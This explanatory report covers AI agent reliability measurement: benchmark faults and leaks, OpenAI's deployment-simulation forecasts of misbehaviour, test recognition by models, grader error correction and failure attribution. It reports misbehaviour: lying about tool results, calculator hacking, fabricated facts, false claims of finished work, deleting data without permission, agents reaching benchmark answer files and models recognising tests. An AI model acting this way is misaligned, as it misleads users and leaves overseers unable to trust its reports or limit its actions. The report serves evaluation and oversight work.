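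In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave three reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Reliability may matter less once accuracy is high enough, though they think high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9% to 99.999%. Reliability may also be improving fast, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt that it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

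These benchmarks are too small to confirm such high accuracy. The study ran 26 τ-bench tasks five times each, for a total of 130 attempts. Passing all of them would at best rule out failure rates above about 2.3%, and a perfect score on GAIA's 825 attempts would rule out rates above 0.36%. The true limits are higher because five runs of the same task aren't independent.

The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark, so the results don't cover other scaffolds. They turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are in normal use.

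### How benchmarks lose value

Some benchmark tasks have wrong answers. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, and Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that version warns that 24 of them have known faults, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives that model an accuracy of 51.6% on all 50 tasks, but in the university's separate results for the 26 tasks it scored 67.7%. It must therefore have passed only about a third of the faulty tasks, though it may have handled some of the others correctly. Faulty keys also make a model look overconfident, because an answer that is both confident and correct can be marked wrong.

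Agents can also find a benchmark's answers during the test. While preparing the final version of their study, the Princeton researchers found that the GAIA answers were in a file that the agents could open. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the questions and answers. Some file paths contained the benchmark's name, from which a model could have inferred that it was being tested. The researchers fixed all three problems. They also fixed bugs that lowered scores, including a missing software component that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Before these repairs, GAIA scores depended partly on how well an agent could find the answers and on whether a task involved a spreadsheet.

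Leaks are hard to avoid because publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them but also means they can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. Keeping the tasks secret would reduce this risk, but then outsiders could not have found the faults in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate fresh variations, for example by renaming database fields or changing the order of a response. The method behind such a benchmark could be public without revealing every task a model will face.

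Even a clean benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. Most models already score close to 1 for recovering from tool faults, so that test barely distinguishes them. The faults were also fairly simple, such as timeouts and server errors, and the researchers say that real systems go through more disruptive changes. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would keep working after a company moved to a new database.

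### Accuracy on fixed tasks and on a wider population

Even if a benchmark has no faults or leaks, its score can be used to estimate either a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks or its accuracy on the larger population of tasks they represent. These two estimates need different margins of error. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST's draft guide identifies two sources of variation in a score. A model may answer the same task differently each time, and a different selection of tasks would have given a different result. Both add uncertainty to the estimate for the larger population, but only the first affects the estimate for the benchmark's own tasks, and running those tasks more times reduces its effect.

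If T is the number of tasks and K the number of runs of each, the margin of error at 95% confidence for the wider population is roughly

1.96 × √((variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / T)

GPT-5.5's results on the 26 τ-bench tasks imply a margin of error of about 16 percentage points after one run of each task and 13 points after five. Even a thousand runs would leave it at nearly 13, because repeating the same tasks doesn't measure performance on others. A five-point difference between two models on τ-bench might be real for those 26 tasks, but it would be poor evidence of how the models compare on airline requests in general.

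The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the wider population of tasks, which they rarely are. Even if they were, that population might not resemble what a company's customers ask, and the company would then have to reweight the results to match its own mix of tasks.

### Harm that a model test may not reach

A model can also do well in tests and still be part of a product that does harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They drew the incidents from three public databases, mostly the OECD's, and classified each by the one failure that most directly led to the harm. In 779 cases (59%), that failure was in how an organisation had designed, deployed or governed the product. Misuse accounted for 297 cases (22%), technical failures of the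 model for 196 (15%), and mishandled data for 59 (4%).

An AI system at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A benchmark could have measured how often the system makes that mistake, but it couldn't have shown that the school would call the police before anyone had looked at the image. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can become dangerous without any single reply breaking a safety rule, so a test that grades replies one at a time can't detect the problem.

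The study is good evidence that many reported harms involve more than a faulty model. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks, because the researchers didn't run any or check which tests the models in these incidents had passed. They also recorded only one failure per incident, which hides model errors that occurred earlier in the chain of events. Two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67 on a scale where 0.80 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions), and the researchers call these findings provisional. The incidents come largely from news and legal reports, which over-represent sudden and shocking events.

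Many of the incidents aren't reliability failures. When pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates, the app worked as designed, so making it more reliable would not have protected the girls.

### One model in different products

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a more general argument. Their subject is alignment, roughly whether a system serves its users' intentions and interests, but the reasoning applies to reliability too. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

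B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (such as prompts, memory and tools), and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises the system. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

Their example is a model that two hospitals use to answer questions about drug interactions. One hospital passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system will catch dangers that the first misses, even though both use the same model with the same benchmark score.

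In one study, two trained coders rated 16 current benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction with users. None of the benchmarks tested whether a system helps users check its answers, for instance by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. The coders gave τ-bench partial credit for considering users' control over how the system does its work, and gave the other benchmarks none. Even WildBench, which draws its tasks from over a million real chatbot logs, scores only a single response to each task against a checklist.

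Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether scaffolding matters, using 180 transcripts from three models with four sets of instructions. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever the instructions, and Llama 4 Scout changed only slightly. A developer therefore can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with its replacement. The experiment varied the instructions but not the users or the workplace, so it supports the part of the argument about S better than the part about C.

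The argument shows that a benchmark score can't establish how a product will behave, but it doesn't show how inaccurate a prediction based on the score would be. A score might still predict failures well in products whose scaffolding is similar to the test's. Internal records have the same limitation, since the logs from one hospital's system can't establish the failure rate of another's.

Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that none of this matters much because companies already measure their deployed systems through usage data and controlled trials of new features. They argue that clicks, response times, customer retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals. A customer who accepts a wrong bill and leaves satisfied would count as a success on most of these measures. Their argument is weaker against a company that grades real conversations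 for mistakes, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, because that company measures the model, scaffolding and users together.

They agree with a stronger version of the objection, that the field should standardise what companies already do. They propose that researchers test different models with the same scaffolding, and that anyone who publishes a result state which model, scaffolding and context it covers.

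## How well private and public data predict failure rates

A benchmark score can't establish how often a product will fail, but it might still predict the failure rate well, and so might a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well different kinds of data predict how often new ChatGPT models misbehave. They made separate forecasts from recent private conversations, a private collection of prompts that had caused failures before, and the public WildChat conversations, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

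Recent private conversations gave better forecasts than the public dataset WildChat, though WildChat was still informative. The collection of past failures poorly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common, even though OpenAI uses it in launch decisions. Forecast quality therefore depended on how OpenAI had chosen the prompts as well as on whether they were private.

### How deployment simulation works

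Deployment simulation replays the openings of real conversations to an unreleased model and measures how often its replies fail. It has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
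3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grading instructions for each one. A grader labels every reply, and the share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model under the same instructions, and the developer compares the two rates.

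Suppose a user discussed a tax return with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to look up a deduction limit. GPT-5.4 would receive the same discussion and request, and the grader might check the model's reply for an invented search result. The simulation stops after that reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The study covered four models that reason at length before answering: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's traffic and about 200,000 from each of the others, and tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

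These categories leave out many ordinary errors. A reply counts as "fabricated facts" only if the model's own reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, so a chatbot's accidental error in calculating a bill would not count. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about how well ordinary errors, as opposed to misbehaviour, can be forecast.

Before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, OpenAI researchers piloted the method by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations and publicly registered their forecasts. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but they produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

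### Predicting whether failures rise or fall

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which uses real ChatGPT prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. If a new model gives more unsafe replies to these prompts than the old one did, the test predicts that failures will rise in real use. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content, so the three model changes in the study provide 27 comparisons.

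The real failure rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 of the 27 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the past-failure test did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those the past-failure test doesn't cover, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases where the rate changed that much.

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five comparisons, where the simulation was right and the past-failure test was wrong. Three of the five concerned extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to any of the past-failure prompts about extremism, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as a miss. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of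 ten comparisons and the past-failure test in seven. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed less than 1.5-fold, the two methods were right eight and nine times, little better than chance.

### Why past failures were a poor guide

Both methods used real, private prompts and differed mainly in how OpenAI chose them. The simulation used a uniform sample of traffic, whereas the other collection contained prompts chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. Such a collection doesn't show how often users send such prompts, and it leaves out prompts that the old models handled well but the new one doesn't.

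Past-failure prompts can wrongly predict whether a new model will fail more often. For violent crime, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of these prompts, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues also converted the past-failure scores into forecasts of failure rates. For each category, they fitted a line relating the three earlier models' scores to their real failure rates, both on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the past-failure prompts on non-violent crime, which produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories. A line fitted to three points is a weak basis for a forecast, so some of the past-failure test's errors may come from the conversion.

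The simulation's overall advantage over these converted scores was just significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the past-failure forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the past-failure test look better.

Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about tests that start from known failures. For Claude Mythos Preview's 2026 system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive act and had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original sessions.

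A company's incident tickets are selected in the same way. Replaying last year's incidents to a new model before launch can show whether it repeats those failures, but this is weak evidence of how often the new model will fail.

### Predicting the failure rate itself

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues usually measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The median error across the study was also a factor of 1.5.

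The forecasts and the real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare would also get a high correlation.

In a harder test, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). These are six of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

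| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had committed in advance to a score that rewards a forecast for making the observed number of failures likely. If a grader finds K failures in N replies, and the forecast rate is p, the score is

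loss = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. Under this rule, an error on a common failure usually costs much more than the same proportional error on a rare one, so a few categories decide the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption on average. It did come out ahead in the first analysis of the blind forecasts, though not significantly, because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers found the mistake, corrected it and published both results.

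They also point out that the simulation did better in the categories that matter most, those whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It beat the no-change assumption in eight of these 11 categories and in three of the other nine. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. Nobody knows before a launch which categories will change that much.

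Developers can still use the simulation to anticipate changes that they could not predict from the old rates. Lying about tool results became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it wrongly predicted an increase in concealed uncertainty, which barely changed. Its forecasts were also too low in eight of the 11 categories of harmful content, which would have made a developer who relied on them too optimistic.

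The worst error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors this large make the method less trustworthy for launch decisions, because a predicted increase in a failure might be an artefact of the simulation.

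Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit step can find new kinds of failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit later detected it in a simulation of that model. For GPT-5.4, they looked for new failures in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred more than about three times per 100,000 conversations, but this assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is weak support for that assumption because it is a single example, was fairly common, and was detected by the audit only in hindsight.

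### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Here the openings match real use, so any remaining error comes from the setting. The difference between this replay and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, comes from the change in openings. In symbols,

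real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new openings) × (replay on new openings / forecast)

The two errors can cancel. If the simulated setting halves a failure's estimated rate and the old openings double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst error would have fallen from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But a new blind forecast would be better evidence of improvement than this explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still called the method experimental and reported that real and replayed GPT-5.4 traffic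 sometimes differed significantly. It also warned that removing personal details from conversations may have led the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

In the typical category, the failure rate also varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes in what users ask may explain part of this, but OpenAI also adjusts a model's instructions after release. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from long periods and now think using only the most recent weeks might have worked better.

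### Replacing private traffic with WildChat

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, but not OpenAI's private ones. To see how much less accurate forecasts from WildChat would be, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the openings of 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies, and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a failure actually occurs 100 times per 100,000 replies, a typical WildChat forecast might be 41 or 244, and a typical private one 57 or 175.

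Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The past-failure test was right in 59% of its 27 comparisons, and simulation with private traffic was right in 74%. The WildChat figure covers a different set of categories, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a random sample of old public conversations seems to have been about as good as OpenAI's private collection of past failures at predicting which model would fail less often.

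*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the WildChat test to five OpenAI models. The real rate was within a factor of 11 of the forecast 95% of the time, so WildChat was better at separating common failures from rare ones than at measuring the rate of any one failure. WildChat also revealed failures specific to one model. GPT-5.1, for example, showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, although the conversations predate the model by more than a year.

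Outsiders have another disadvantage, because companies usually hide a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's grader uses that reasoning to detect dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues withheld it, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the error rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Withholding the reasoning mattered most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling the error, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning showed uncertainty.

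WildChat predicted failure rates least accurately for failures that involve tools or long tasks. In six such categories, including lying about tool results and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all the dishonesty categories was only 3.6-fold. The weakness is still unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

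It's also unclear how well WildChat would predict failures in other companies' models, since its conversations came from people using ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of those models were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two tests ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

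This agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches real use, because the researchers had no real failure rates for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly followed instructions. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Another judge produced almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

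### Simulating agents that use tools

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step often depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems, where it might leak data or delete files. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses.

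The researchers tested the simulation on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and chose which was real. At first, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the stand-in model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

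Sessions can look realistic enough to fool a judge and still have the wrong failure rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, most failure rates differed from the real ones by no more than chance could explain. This tests the replay setting but not the forecast of a new model's failure rates, because that model's users may give it different work.

OpenAI now runs simulated coding sessions before releases. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed 54,218 internal tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so the company treats the result as evidence about its internal use and not as a direct measure of what customers will see.

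### Whether models recognise the simulation

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failure rate in real use. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all ordinary tests, often because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". It judged only 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

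Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning, because recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In real traffic, the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of cases. In ordinary tests, the share ranged from 0.84% to 76%, with the highest figures in tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on every measure the researchers used.

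Simulated coding sessions have been less convincing with newer models. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that suspicion of a test explains the difference, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. A judge model mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The result in the earlier experiment was closer to 50%, but that experiment used a different judge and different tasks.

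Outside testers had similar results with Anthropic's models. They reproduced real tasks with test software and asked each model which transcripts came from real use. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Evidently, models can sometimes tell a simulation from real use even when it starts from a real task.

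A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues noted that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens in real use too. This trigger for suspicion may be hard to remove.

### Limits of the study and attempts to repeat it

Williams and colleagues used the same grader for the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader misses half of all failures, a forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its grader's results, and the grader's accuracy needs a separate check. For dishonesty, that accuracy depends on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

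The forecasts also apply only to the kind of traffic the openings came from, which excluded business accounts, for example. All four models were closely related, so the study can't show how well the method would work after a large jump in abilities or after a new feature changes what people ask for.

OpenAI puts the practical limit for predicting rare failures at about one in 200,000 messages. To find rarer ones, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskiest conversations and reweighting the results. This would still miss a danger that arises only from a new ability that users of the old model never tried to use.

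OpenAI also has an interest in the result because it studied its own models, and it chose the failure categories and supplied the grader. The researchers reduced this problem by registering their forecasts and by publishing a correction, after which the forecasts were no longer more accurate than the no-change assumption. But outsiders still can't check the failure counts because they can't see the data.

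No other laboratory or outside group appears to have published a replication. Anthropic replayed destructive coding sessions to compare two models, but didn't forecast a failure rate and check it after release. The closest example from another industry is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper about customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. It describes simulations that run 100 customer conversations in under ten minutes, with made-up responses from any tool that could change an account. The simulations exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers. Nubank uses the simulations to screen out bad versions and relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

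## How an organisation analyses its own failures

Benchmarks and simulations estimate how often a system fails, but the company that runs it also has to find out why it fails and whether the fixes work. Most of the methods for this come from reliability engineering, statistics and social science. To see how they are used together, suppose a phone company runs an AI agent that answers billing questions, can issue refunds of up to $100 and handles 100,000 conversations a month. All figures for this company are invented.

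### Defining failures and logging use

The company first writes down what counts as a failure. If staff decided case by case after seeing the results, the definition could drift toward whatever made the month look acceptable. The definition has to cover what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked" when there may be no reservation in the database. Similarly, the phone company's agent fails if it announces a refund it hasn't issued.

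Each failure also gets a severity level.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money goes to the wrong person, or private data leaks | The agent shows one customer another customer's bill |
| 2 | The customer is likely to act on something false | The agent quotes an out-of-date price |
| 3 | The customer loses time | The agent asks three times for the same account number |

The company then logs every conversation, including the successful ones. Pan and colleagues recommend linking each task to the software version, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it checked and any human intervention. If engineers have these details only for failed conversations, they can't tell whether a detail that looks suspicious is just as common in the rest. For example, 70% of failed conversations might have used the price-lookup tool. That would be a strong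 reason to investigate the tool if only 10% of all conversations used it, but little reason if 70% did.

### Sampling the traffic as well as the complaints

Failures that users complain about are the easiest to find, but Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. Agents can also fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that traditional programs raise an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent may carry on and deliver a wrong result. Anthropic therefore also reads a random sample of all its conversations.

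Suppose staff read a random sample of 2,000 of one month's 100,000 conversations and find 30 failures, or 1.5%. That rate implies about 1,500 failures in the whole month, with a margin of error of about 530 either way. If customers reported 90 real failures that month, they reported only about 6% of the estimated total.

The company still needs the complaints, because a random sample of 2,000 will usually miss a failure that happens only five times a month, such as showing a customer someone else's bill. The complaints help show which kinds of failure exist, and the sample shows how common the frequent ones are. A failure rate calculated from the two combined would not be accurate for either.

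### Building categories from the cases

Staff sort the failed conversations using open coding, a social science method in which they start without a list of categories. They read each case and briefly note what went wrong. Then they group similar notes, name and define the groups, and go back over the earlier cases. They stop when new cases no longer need new categories.

A ready-made list of categories would be quicker, but it can hide what the failures have in common. A reader choosing between "made-up fact", "tool error" and "other" might file a wrong roaming price under "made-up fact" and an expired discount under "other". A reader writing free notes might see that the agent had read an old web page both times, and create the category "out-of-date price".

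*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* used expert readers in this way on 150 records of AI agents working in teams. The readers identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. The researchers then built a language-model labeller to apply these categories to more records. The phone company could do the same once its staff have checked a sample of the model's labels.

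Categories are only useful if different people apply them in the same way. To test this, two staff members label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading when failures are rare. Two people who each marked a random 2% of conversations as failures would agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

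Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two staff members, Ana and Ben, label 200 conversations.

| | Ben: failure | Ben: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: failure | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: no failure | 10 | 160 | 170 |
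| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 180 of the 200 cases, so pₒ is 0.90. Each marks 15% as failures, so by chance they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the cases. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

The 20 disagreements show where the definition is unclear. Perhaps most concern refunds that the agent said would arrive "soon" and that took ten days. The company then writes a rule for such promises, and Ana and Ben label a fresh set. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, reported a kappa of 0.89 after two raters at Microsoft had refined their rules in this way. With only 31 incidents, the 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), however, four expert annotators reached only 0.40 on one category, measured by a version of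 kappa for more than two people.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. If Ana and Ben both believe an expired discount still applies, they will give the same wrong label.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Level 1 failures are too rare for staff to count by reading 2,000 conversations, so the company has a model grader read all of them. The grader flags 80 conversations per 100,000. Some of the flags are false, and the grader also misses some real failures. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good conversations that it flags. Together they determine the flagged rate:

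flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. If the phone company's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 50 per 100,000, the true rate is (0.0008 − 0.0005) / (0.8 − 0.0005), or about 37.5 per 100,000. Of the 80 flags per 100,000, about 30 are real failures and 50 are false alarms, and the grader misses another seven or eight failures.

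Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected rate can also be too low, because misses outnumber false alarms when the thing being counted is common. For this grader, misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is about one in 400, so the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is lower than that and too low when it is higher.

The company has to estimate the grader's error rates from conversations that people have also labelled, and when failures are rare, even 10,000 labels can leave the failure rate very uncertain. Suppose staff confirm that 10,000 conversations were good, and the grader flags five of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 50 per 100,000, but with only five cases the real rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 117. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 80 per 100,000.

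Reading the 80 flagged conversations would take staff less time. If they confirm 30 as real failures, the company can divide 30 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.8 to get an estimate of 37.5 failures per 100,000, without needing the false-positive rate. It can estimate the sensitivity by running the grader on known failures, but most of those will come from complaints and may be easier to spot than failures that nobody noticed. If the grader actually catches only half of all level 1 failures, the true rate is 60 per 100,000.

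### Finding the cause

A category such as "out-of-date price" describes a failure without explaining it. Pan and colleagues suggest looking for causes at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. A wrong price may have causes at several of these levels: the search tool returned an old page, the agent didn't check the date, and nobody at the company was responsible for deleting expired offers. Deleting the old page would fix this error, but the company might prevent similar ones by making someone responsible for deleting expired offers.

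Finding the cause of a failure in a long agent run takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this task, called automated failure attribution. The model is given the record of a failed run and has to identify the agent and the step responsible.

That step has more than one reasonable definition. Suppose the phone company's agent opens an old price list at step 3, calculates a refund from it at step 7, and sends the money at step 12. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, which is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. That is step 12 if the company can't reverse the payment, because until then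 the agent could still have checked the price.

Current models often pick the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step 43% to 52% of the time on runs that averaged nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on runs that averaged 29. They were better at naming the right agent, which Opus 5 did in 82% of the longer runs. Judging from the scores, there were only 28 longer runs, so small differences between models mean little.

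*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures from ordinary agent runs with a median length of 145 steps. In half of them, the original error came at least 48 steps before the end. The best of six methods found the exact step of that error in 24.1% of cases, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 13% and 30% on a subset of 200 runs, depending on the method.

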